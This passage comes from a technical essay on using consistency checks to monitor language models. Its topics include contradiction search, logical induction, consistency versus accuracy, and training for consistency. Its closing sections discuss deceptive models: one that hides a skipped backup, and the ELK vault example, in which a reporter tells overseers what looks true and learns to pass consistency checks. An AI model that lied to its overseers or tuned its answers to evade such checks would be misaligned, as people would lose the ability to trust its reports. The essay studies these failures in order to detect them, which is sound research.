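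These figures overstate how well both remedies work, because retrieval selects similar statements, and the checker is most likely to be wrong about those. Semnani and colleagues found that all the systems they tested often confused different people or things with the same name. CLAIRE also wrongly flagged rounded figures, translated titles, and facts about different periods. It could treat "Alice believes Earth is flat" as inconsistent with "Bob believes Earth is round". Very few random pairs of statements would cause such mistakes, but many retrieved pairs would.

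A second judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, so it should see the original passages as well as the extracted claims. It may also need to examine how the checker obtained the answers. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, one answer option began with the same token as the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. The apparent conflicts exposed this fault in the test, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run.

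The checker can also use a filter that needs little computation to choose which statements to check more intensively. Semnani and colleagues used a filter to build their benchmark. Of the facts that passed it and a check for bad extraction, 34.7% were inconsistent, compared with 3.3% in their random sample of Wikipedia. The two samples came from different sets of articles, and the 3.3% is a lower bound, so the filter's effect may be smaller than the tenfold difference suggests. Even so, an annotator would find conflicts much faster in the filtered list, though nobody knows how many the filter discarded.

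### More candidates or better judgements

Once a checker retrieves a reasonable number of candidates, retrieving more may help little. Semnani and colleagues varied how many search steps CLAIRE took and how many passages each search returned. More passages generally helped, but changed the results by less than 3%. Letting the system search repeatedly, instead of judging one batch of 20 passages, raised its chance of ranking an inconsistent fact above a consistent one from 78.5% to 80.9% on their validation set. Removing the step that reordered passages by relevance lowered that chance to 78.1%.

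The choice of judge made a larger difference. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B lowered CLAIRE's score from 80.9% to 69.5%. Replacing it with o3-mini, a reasoning model, lowered the score to 68.1%, although o3-mini was about as accurate as GPT-4o at giving yes-or-no verdicts. This seems to be because o3-mini nearly always gave scores close to 0 or 1, which makes doubtful cases hard to rank. A monitor that uses scores to decide what people read first needs a judge that gives intermediate scores to uncertain cases.

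Longer reasoning can help a great deal when finding the contradiction takes several steps. In one test, *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about the relative positions of fictional places. The models had to either infer the relation between two places or point out that the statements were inconsistent.

| Model | Contradictions noticed |
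| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% |
| o1-mini | 91% |
| o4-mini | 99% |

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 provide the fairest comparison in the table because they share a base model, but R1 was trained for long reasoning. The OpenAI models differ in more ways. The test contained only contradictory sets, so a model that called everything inconsistent would have scored 100%. The results therefore show that reasoning models miss fewer contradictions of this kind, but not whether they raise fewer false alarms. For statements this regular, a solver would find every contradiction with almost no computation.

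### Searching for the worst violations

So far the checker has searched a fixed log. When it can also query the model, it can search for the questions most likely to expose a contradiction. Fluri and colleagues tested this kind of search on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human.

The researchers generated chess positions without pawns or castling rights. The orientation of the board doesn't matter in these positions, so turning it around should not change the evaluation by the engine, Leela, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They compared two ways of finding positions where the evaluation did change, each limited to 50,000 positions, and one of these was random search, which only generated positions.

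The other method was a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random change. It began with 1,000 random positions and measured how much Leela's evaluation of each one changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It selected the positions with the largest changes, swapped pieces between pairs of them, and made small random alterations, such as moving a piece to an empty square. After up to 20 rounds, it started again with new random positions. It needed only Leela's evaluations, not access to the engine's internal workings.

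| Change in evaluation | Random search | Genetic search, three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

Genetic search found fewer small violations but more severe ones. Fluri and colleagues describe the gain as up to ninefold, which matches the bottom row in the first run. The exact ratio is uncertain because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five. The random test may have had an advantage on small violations because, in their main experiment, Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest change over several rotations and reflections, whereas the genetic search used only the half-turn.

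A monitor could search for questions in the same way, by repeatedly rewording those that produced the largest violations. This requires a measure of how large a violation is, such as the arbitrage metric for probabilities. A check that detects only whether two answers conflict doesn't show which failed attempts came close.

Such a search also tends to find flaws in the checks themselves. Turning a chessboard gives an exactly equivalent position, so every large difference must be Leela's error, but a paraphrase can slightly change a question's meaning. A search for the largest disagreement between two wordings will tend to select pairs that don't quite mean the same thing, so its alarms need more careful verification than those from random questions.

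Its results don't show how common violations are either. A genetic search might find 45 severe failures that are all variations on one position, so 45 alarms could come from a single fault.

### When the model itself thinks longer

Fluri and colleagues also varied how much Leela searched before evaluating a position, so the extra computation went to the monitored model instead of the checker. The test used positions from real games and compared Leela's evaluation before and after its own recommended move. If the move is the best one, the evaluation should barely change. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, which fell to zero after the move it had recommended.

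Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on their size. Violations above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5% of positions, and those above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of violations fell in almost a straight line as search increased. If that trend continued, cutting violations a hundredfold would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

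Stronger models may therefore still make these errors, but too rarely for random testing to find. A checker needs about 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that occurs in one test out of 10,000. If a better choice of tests raised that rate ninefold, the checker would need about 3,300.

### Putting pressure on the right place

The checker can also improve its chances of finding a contradiction by changing the part of a question that matters most to the answer. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts from the facts of a legal case whether there was a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each of 500 cases, and checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed.

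Changing a randomly chosen fact rarely flipped the prediction, and only when the model had already been close to 50%. Rewording the fact that the model's final attention layer weighted most heavily reversed half of the predictions that there was no violation and 7% of the predictions that there was one. Each test still changed only one fact, so the improvement came from knowing which one to change.

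This test needs access to the model's attention weights. Users of a closed model could approximate it by removing each fact in turn and seeing which removal changes the answer most. For a case with 20 facts, that takes 21 questions before the paraphrase test begins, so this approach makes sense mainly for important decisions.

Changing the format of a question can also expose conflicts that repetition misses. Dragonevskiy tested small language models on questions about capitals, ages, mountains, rivers and some fictional things. For Qwen2.5 7B, the median guaranteed profit from bets within a single format was almost zero. But buying a claim at the price from a Russian yes-or-no question and selling it at the price from an English true-or-false question gave an average profit of 6.4% of the stake. For 13% of the claims, the profit exceeded 25%, so the two probabilities differed by more than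 50 percentage points.

These conflicts were concentrated in a few subjects. When Dragonevskiy measured the profit from negations and rewordings, the median for this model was 43% for comparisons of mountain heights and 48% for river lengths, but close to zero for capitals and ages. A monitor that finds such a pattern should shift computation towards the subjects where the profit is high. But a low profit doesn't show that the model's beliefs about a subject are sound, because some of this model's apparent coherence came from overconfidence.

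A program can learn some of this targeting by itself. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy gave a small neural network a choice of eight sets of bets. Four rested on a real logical relation, such as a claim and its negation. The other four were decoys that could never guarantee a profit, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network's inputs were the model's probabilities and surface features such as shared words, with no labels showing which sets were genuine. Over training, the share of its budget that it put on the genuine sets rose from about 50% to 75%. Choosing among eight prepared options is far easier than finding related claims in months of text, but even a filter this crude would reduce the number of computationally heavy comparisons.

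### A theory of searching for inconsistency over time

All of these methods leave some incoherence undiscovered. The theory of *logical induction* describes what it would mean for a reasoner to handle undiscovered incoherence as well as possible, given that no reasoner can work out every consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley developed the theory in *Logical Induction* (2016).

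*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) starts from a flaw in ordinary probability theory. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because that follows from the rules of arithmetic, a reasoner with coherent probabilities must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Giving it a 10% chance is therefore incoherent, even though that is a sensible estimate for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. The Dutch book argument is too strict in the same way because, as the paper explains, a bettor can win for certain just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. The paper therefore protects the reasoner only against bettors who also have limited computing power.

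The theory treats each logical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on day n is the share's price that day. A slow *deductive process* proves theorems and adds them to a public list. *Traders* use past prices to decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

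A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for $5. The deductive process then proves that at least one of A and B is true. The shares are now worth at least $10, so the trader has gained at least $5, even if nobody ever finds out which is true. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase every day.

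A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that the deductive process hasn't yet ruled out. A sequence of prices satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it, and a reasoner with such prices is a *logical inductor*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the same criterion as a way for a reasoner to update its confidence while proofs are still being discovered.

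### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can satisfy this criterion. Their algorithm has three parts.

- A *budgeter* scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a fixed amount.
- A *trading firm* combines efficient traders into one, considering one more of them each day. It includes each trader at every possible budget, and gives less weight to larger budgets and to traders later in the list.
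- A *market maker* looks at the firm's strategy for day n and searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

Suitable prices always exist because the theory requires each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, it does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once.

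The firm's total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If an efficient trader could exploit the prices, the firm's gains would also grow without limit, because the firm includes a budgeted copy of that trader with some fixed weight, and the weights are small enough that all the other traders together can lose at most $2. That would contradict the $1 cap, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

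### What the theory guarantees

The prices of a logical inductor eventually settle on coherent values. If a price kept moving up and down by a substantial amount, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If the final prices broke a law of probability, a trader could profit from the discrepancy every day.

Coherence after infinite time would be of little use alone, but a logical inductor also learns patterns before the deductive process can verify them. Suppose that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input n proves it for that input, but may take much longer than n days. A logical inductor nevertheless learns to assign the nth case a probability close to 1 by day n. If it didn't, a trader could profit by buying these cases cheaply and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician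 G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

For every margin of error, there is a day after which the nth case is within that margin on day n, but the theory puts no limit on how late that day may be.

No program can compute a general limit of this kind. Suppose one could take any sentence and any margin, and calculate a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. Then we could decide whether a given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether, for some margin, the price is too low after the calculated day. One of these searches would always succeed, because the final price of a sentence that isn't a theorem is always below $1. But Church and Turing showed that no general method for deciding provability can exist.

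The algorithm is also far too slow to use. The market maker finds its prices by brute force, checking each candidate set against every relevant combination of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that it has no method for choosing what to reason about. Making that choice is much of a contradiction monitor's work.

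### Why a deployed model does not inherit the guarantee

In this picture, the monitored model is the market and the checker is one trader or a small group of traders. The guarantee applies to a market whose prices already take every efficient trader into account. But a language model's training doesn't search for answers that no bettor can profit from, and its weights usually stay fixed between updates, so a conflict the checker finds one day will probably still be there the next.

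Much of what a monitor checks also falls outside the theory's main setting, in which a deductive process proves statements such as theorems about arithmetic. Such a process can't prove that a backup ended at 2:00.

Even for mathematical statements, it is impossible to tell from a finite log whether a model satisfies the criterion. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the whole sequence satisfies it, because a trader can't make unlimited gains from finitely many days of bad prices. A logical inductor could therefore contradict itself in every statement it makes during the years a company uses it, and a model that passes every check in those years might still be exploitable afterwards.

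The theory is still useful for designing a checker. It suggests keeping many simple strategies for finding conflicts, starting each with a small compute budget, and adding new ones over time. A monitor could then give larger budgets to the strategies that find real conflicts. Dragonevskiy's small network is a modest version of this idea. But each success has to be a verified conflict, or the monitor will give larger budgets to the strategies that produce the most convincing false alarms.

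### Where to spend the next call

The table shows what an operator would gain from 20,000 more calls to a language model by using them all in one way.

| Use of the budget | What 20,000 calls buy | Failures it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More samples | 59 answers to each of 339 questions | Answers that vary from run to run |
| Larger groups | Every trio among 50 statements | Conflicts that no pair contains |
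| Longer derivations | 2,000 groups, with ten times as much reasoning about each | Conflicts that take many steps to derive |
| Better-chosen questions | The 20 most similar earlier statements for each of 1,000 | Conflicts hidden among many unrelated statements |

The checker should take more samples when it's unclear whether an answer is stable. Once ten answers agree, repeating the question a hundred times will seldom be worthwhile unless rare errors matter a great deal. Using a language model to judge every trio of statements is almost never worthwhile. If the checker can translate the statements for a solver, it should use the solver on large groups. Otherwise, it should form trios only from statements about the same thing.

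Longer derivations help when the checker has the right statements but fails to detect how they conflict. If the conflicting statements never appear together, as in most of the errors that MOSAIC missed, longer derivations don't help, and the checker needs better retrieval or new questions. Better-chosen questions also seem to be the most promising way to find rare, severe errors in strong models, though the best evidence for this comes from chess.

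Some of the budget should go to checking groups chosen at random, even though this will find fewer conflicts per call. If 3,000 random checks of some kind find no violation, the operator can be 95% confident that the checker would report a violation in fewer than 0.1% of such checks. A targeted search that finds nothing doesn't allow a similar estimate, because nobody knows how much of the problem it covered.

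## How far consistency tracks truth

Passing 3,000 random checks without a violation is good evidence that a model is consistent on those kinds of questions. It is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model can hold false beliefs and still pass every check, even if it isn't trying to deceive.

### False beliefs that pass

A consistency check can expose a model's false belief only if the model also generates a claim that conflicts with it. Suppose a model believes that a company's servers are in Dublin when they are in Frankfurt. It generates the claims that the servers run on Irish time and that the Irish regulator oversees their data. Both follow from the false belief, so a checker finds no conflict. Dragonevskiy gives the extreme case of a coherent flat-earther, whom no bettor can exploit by logic alone.

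The checker may also share the model's error. Suppose both treat every fourth year as a leap year. The checker would then accept the model's incorrect answer that 2100 will have 366 days, and would report a violation if the model gave the correct answer, 365. Two different models are less likely to share an error than two copies of one model, but *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* cites several studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes.

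A checker can find few contradictions in vague answers. "The backup usually finishes in good time" is compatible with almost anything the model might say about the schedule, and "unknown" adds no commitment at all. Answering 50% to every question is the equivalent for probabilities. A forecaster that does this passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, including negation and expected evidence (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). It also passes the conjunction check, because the conjunction of two 50% events may have any probability from 0 to 50%. It fails the conditional probability check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and two other checks that add or multiply probabilities.

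A forecaster who is certain of one complete outcome passes all ten checks, because their probabilities are coherent whatever questions the checker asks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Finally, an error can go unnoticed because nobody asks about its subject. A model may wrongly believe that the nightly backup includes the billing database, and the subject may not come up until the database fails. Adding questions never lowers the total incoherence a checker finds, and may raise it. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks separately and then added questions about both together, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024 on average, which is more than the total of 0.0021 in their main test of that model.

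### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency and truth may tend to go together, even if consistency doesn't guarantee truth. Paleka and colleagues tested this by comparing forecasters' consistency violations with their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The table gives violations on the arbitrage metric, the profit that a bettor can guarantee. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

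| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The figures of 0.92 and −0.36 are the highest and lowest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two sets of questions and two metrics), so both are probably partly due to chance. The study had 15 forecasters but excluded any that did worse than 0.25, which leaves at most 14. With 14 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.76 to 0.98 for the first figure and −0.75 to 0.21 for the second. The second figure, which is the negation result, is therefore compatible with no relation. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the forecasters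 were the same model with and without written reasoning, so they weren't independent.

The correlation also depends on the choice of metric. For expected evidence on the forecasting-site questions, it is 0.20 with the arbitrage metric and 0.77 with the frequentist one, although both metrics score the same forecasts.

A further difficulty is that a more capable model may be better at both logic and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this, and report how well forecasting accuracy correlates with scores on the college-level part of MMLU, a general exam for language models. The correlations are 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions, somewhat below the figures for all ten checks combined. This suggests that consistency may carry information beyond general ability, but it doesn't settle the matter. Suppose violations and MMLU errors had a correlation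 of 0.7 with each other. Holding MMLU scores constant would then reduce the 0.62 in the table to

(0.62 − 0.55 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.55²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.39.

Paleka and colleagues don't report the figure that this calculation needs.

The closest thing to a replication on newer models is Andrews and Sarkar's test of 15 models on stock returns. The models' ranking by incoherence closely matched their ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (identical rankings would give 1). I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed reliably in accuracy.

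Some of the link between coherence and accuracy is also arithmetic, because correcting incoherent forecasts lowers their total squared error whatever the outcome. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, at least one of the 14 probabilities would have to move by about 0.2 to make the set coherent. The correction would improve its average Brier score by at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, which is 15% of the gap between the best and worst models. Memorisation could also contribute, since several of the models may have been trained on the actual returns, and a model that has memorised the outcome can be both coherent and accurate. Memorisation can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, because it came out before the test period.

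Simple checks may also stop distinguishing between models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on whether their probabilities were consistent across mutually exclusive outcomes and across outcomes where one implies another, such as bitcoin ending the year above $220,000 and above $200,000. Most models did very well on both, so the scores are little help in identifying the best forecaster.

### When a model agrees with itself

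These correlations compare one model with another, but a monitor usually watches a single model and needs to know which of its answers are wrong. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig compared different models as well as answers from the same model, and found a less reassuring pattern.

In a test of *generator-evaluator agreement*, a model produces something with a given property, then judges in a separate prompt whether its output has that property. One of the 12 tests in the suite has the model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answer the new question. If it picks another option, it has applied the concept inconsistently. The scores account for agreement by chance.

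The researchers then compared ten models' agreement scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. They grouped the mistakes by concept, such as triage, and controlled for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions. Models with higher agreement made more of the mistakes. They estimated that a model scoring 0.3 higher on agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, would have about 40% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

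Within a single model, the relation almost disappeared. How consistently a model applied a concept barely predicted how often it made mistakes involving that concept. The relation across models is therefore a warning against choosing the most self-consistent model for a job, but it doesn't help a monitor decide which of a model's subjects to examine.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the forecasting studies, because agreeing with one's own output is different from giving coherent answers to separate questions. A model that approves whatever it writes will score well on many of these tests, but it will also approve its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this bias from real consistency. The association also became much weaker when they removed one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it.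 The study covered only ten models and included no experiment that changed a model's consistency, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes.

### Correcting violations automatically

If consistent models tend to forecast better, making a model more consistent might improve its forecasts. Correcting a group of incoherent forecasts in the right way always lowers their total error.

Correcting an inconsistency can make a single forecast worse. Suppose a model gives 80% to an event and 40% to its negation, and a correction lowers each by 10 percentage points. If the event happens, the squared error on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.09. The total error still falls, but only because the error on the negated question drops from 0.16 to 0.09.

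ArbitrageForecaster, the system that Paleka and colleagues built, takes a question, generates related ones, asks the underlying model about each, corrects the answers as a group and returns only the corrected forecast for the original question. Its forecasts can still be inconsistent, even on the check used to correct them. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster averages each answer with the answer to the next paraphrase, so it gives about 55% to the original and 65% to the first paraphrase, which still disagree. Applying the correction repeatedly brings them closer.

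The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on questions from news articles. Each of the last three columns gives the results after four rounds of correction for one kind of check.

| Share of checks failed | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Conjunction | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
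| Conditional probability | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Expected evidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| *Brier score* | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced failures on the check it targeted. Correcting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and more than tripled the failures on conjunctions. It may have carried errors from the negated questions into the answers to the original ones. The other two corrections improved accuracy slightly, but nearly all of that gain came in the first round. Averaging several answers might have produced the same gain without any consistency rule. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the gains in consistency didn't reliably extend to other checks or improve accuracy.

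Dragonevskiy also corrected a small model's answers without training it, and found the opposite pattern. Reconciling claims with their negations raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, while reconciling two versions of the same claim lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. Whether a correction helps seems to depend on which of the conflicting answers the model tends to get right, and that can't be determined from the conflict.

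Fluri and colleagues tried a simpler method, telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Strong violations of the negation rule (more than 20 percentage points) fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and strong violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to about five cases, so both may be due to chance. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the same prompt made paraphrase consistency worse but improved consistency with Bayes' rule. There is no evidence from either model that consistency on one check extends to the rest.

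### Training for consistency

Training a model for consistency could in principle work better than correcting it afterwards. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise models directly for self-consistency. They attribute several persistent faults, including confident wrong answers and incomplete logical generalisation, to specifying and judging each output separately.

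Dragonevskiy gives a mathematical reason why ordinary training on text may leave a model inconsistent. Suppose half of the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and a writer's style correctly indicates their side 70% of the time. A model that predicts this text as well as possible will assign the claim a probability of 70% after a prompt in one style and 30% after a prompt in the other. More text of the same kind won't remove the difference, because the training never compares the two answers.

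Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on factual questions and added a penalty for any profit that a bettor could guarantee from inconsistencies in the model's probabilities. The bets used a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two question formats. Across four runs, the typical profit from negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the facts alone. But in two of the runs, the model did no better than chance on questions that required following a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that when training went wrong, the model could give 50% to everything, or give confident answers that agreed with each other but were unrelated to the truth.

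A second experiment added a penalty for errors on claims with known answers. It also saved the best version from each run, so the labels may not account for all of the results. Over ten runs, the profit from negations averaged 0.0015, and accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for training on the facts alone. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. The consistency penalty still mattered, because the extra labels alone did not reduce disagreement between question formats. But a 7-billion-parameter model was less stable with the same settings, and one of its four runs fell to 51.3% accuracy.

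Training for accurate forecasts also made Chandak and colleagues' model more consistent, cutting its average violation on the arbitrage metric by 15%. Violations fell by 75% for conjunctions, 67% for consequence and 33% for paraphrases, but consistency on negation got worse. The overall reduction on the frequentist metric was only 4%.

### When a check becomes a target

A check loses value as evidence once developers train a model to pass it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

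Suppose that half of all models are reliable on some subject. Reliable models pass a check 95% of the time and unreliable ones 40% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a model is reliable from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%.

Now suppose that developers train models on the check until reliable ones pass it 99% of the time and unreliable ones 97%. A pass then raises the probability that a model is reliable from 50% to only about 50.5%. A violation still proves that at least one answer is wrong, provided the check is sound.

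Training a model to be consistent can also hide errors that a monitor would otherwise have found. Suppose a model correctly says in English that billing uses REST, but says in French that it uses GraphQL. A consistency penalty disappears whether both answers become "REST" or both become "GraphQL". In the second case, the model is now wrong in both languages, and the monitor has no contradiction to detect.

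One remedy is to leave some kinds of consistency check out of training. For example, ArbitrageForecaster's correction looked successful on the negation check alone, but the conjunction check showed that the forecasts had become less coherent in another way. Holding back particular questions isn't enough, because a model can learn a rule and apply it to new questions of the same form.

Rewording a check used in training can be enough to show that it exaggerates the improvement. Dragonevskiy trained a second model, Phi-3.5, with a Russian phrase meaning roughly "it is not the case that" and tested it with one meaning roughly "it is false that". The typical profit was nearly 700 times as high with the new phrase, but still only 0.005. A model trained without the penalty had a typical profit of 0.126, so most of the improvement was real.

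Held-out consistency checks can't detect every failure, though. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the penalty didn't cover checks on chains of comparisons, and all four runs did better on those checks than the model trained on facts alone. Two of the four answered comparison questions no better than chance, but the checks measured only whether their probabilities fitted together.

Paleka and colleagues suggest two other remedies. One is to draw a few kinds of check at random for each training question, which takes less compute than using all of them. A forecaster who always says 50% would pass three checks drawn from their ten about 29% of the time on a single question, but would almost never pass on all of a hundred questions. The other is to have an adversary keep generating checks that it predicts the model will fail.

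Dragonevskiy's small network, which learned to choose among eight sets of bets, is a limited test of the second idea. Training against it removed nearly all the profit from negations and kept accuracy on facts at 83.6%, but accuracy on chains of comparisons averaged only 73.5%, compared with 94.0% for the model trained on facts alone. Dragonevskiy hasn't tested such an adversary on free text. A stronger adversary would find more contradictions, but it would not detect a false belief if the model also accepted the belief's consequences.

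A monitor therefore needs some questions with known answers, which it should keep out of training too. Questions on only some subjects can reveal that a model has started assigning 50% to every claim or has become confident at random. They should include subjects close to the model's work, since a model can be accurate about capital cities but wrong about the company's servers.

Another useful test, which requires no labels, is to compare the model's confidence in claims about real things with its confidence in claims about invented ones. Dragonevskiy found that SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was much more confident about the real ones, as it should be. Qwen2.5 7B was nearly certain of most claims of both kinds, although it had done well on many of the consistency checks.

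## Whether a deceptive model can keep its story straight

Unlike the honest mistakes in the last section, a deceptive model's lies conflict with what it represents as true, which may make them easier to catch. Suppose a model skipped Tuesday's backup but reports that it ran. A checker can ask how long the backup took, how much space it used, and why the list of available backups has no entry for Tuesday. A truthful model can answer all of these from the same facts. A lying model has to work out what else would be true if its story were, and make each answer fit the others, its earlier statements and any records it hasn't seen. This extra work may eventually produce a contradiction.

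Whether the hope is sound depends on whether a consistent false story exists, and on how much work it takes to find one.

### Two reporters that agree in training

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the best-known theoretical treatment, describes a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery and chooses actions by predicting what the camera will show. Some actions protect the diamond, but others let a robber take it while the camera shows it still in place. A *predictor* that forecasts the picture correctly must somehow represent which of these is happening. The problem is to train a *reporter*, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

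People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. The *direct translator* turns what the predictor represents into an answer. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. They differ only when the video would mislead a person, which is when the answer matters most. The human simulator could then give false answers without any intent to deceive, even though the system represents the truth. The unsupervised probes that tracked Alice's opinion had a similar problem.

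Christiano and colleagues considered penalising the reporter for inconsistencies across different inputs. If two robberies are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, the human simulator will report tampering only in that one. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions to the problem, gives a sharper example. A robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Putting up the screen takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is gone after the ninth and safe after the tenth.

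This check needs a way to tell when two situations are nearly the same, and the predictor's internal state may not provide one. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" changes the state only slightly, even though the new sentence describes a very different situation.

### A correlation that shouldn't be there

Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the system stops them. On typical inputs, the system has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time.

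Some of the system's actions have a harmless-looking feature, X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location. This can corrupt nearby memory and help take over the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives a 49% chance of tampering when X is present. A person can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%.

When X is present, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50% to the diamond looking safe. The human simulator uses that figure and models what a person would conclude from a picture of a safe diamond. The person considered tampering and a successful defence equally likely beforehand, so the simulator splits the 50% evenly and assigns about 25% to each. The person also thinks it very unlikely that both happened, because either one alone would explain the picture. The table compares the two reporters' answers over many inputs with X.

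| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The human simulator reports both events about a twelfth as often as independence would imply. (If the person treats the two events as independent, the exact figure is closer to 0.25%, which widens the gap.) In 200 inputs with X, we would expect about 12 cases of both under independence, but the human simulator would report about one.

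The missing cases show how the human simulator gets its answers. It reasons backwards from the picture, and once tampering explains the picture, it no longer needs a successful defence to explain it. Events in the vault itself need not follow that pattern. An overseer could notice the pattern without knowing what happened in any of the cases, even if no two answers contradict each other.

In a real vault the two events might also be negatively correlated, perhaps because the system has the resources for only one of them. Christiano and colleagues reply that the human simulator will still show a stronger negative correlation than the direct translator whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe given X. The overseer can run the reporter on many inputs to find out whether people underestimate this, and therefore which direction of correlation to penalise.

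### Aiming only to look consistent

Once training penalises such patterns, a bad reporter can succeed by giving whatever answers pass people's consistency checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible. If it weren't, consistency checks alone would determine the truth, but people usually need something more, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories.

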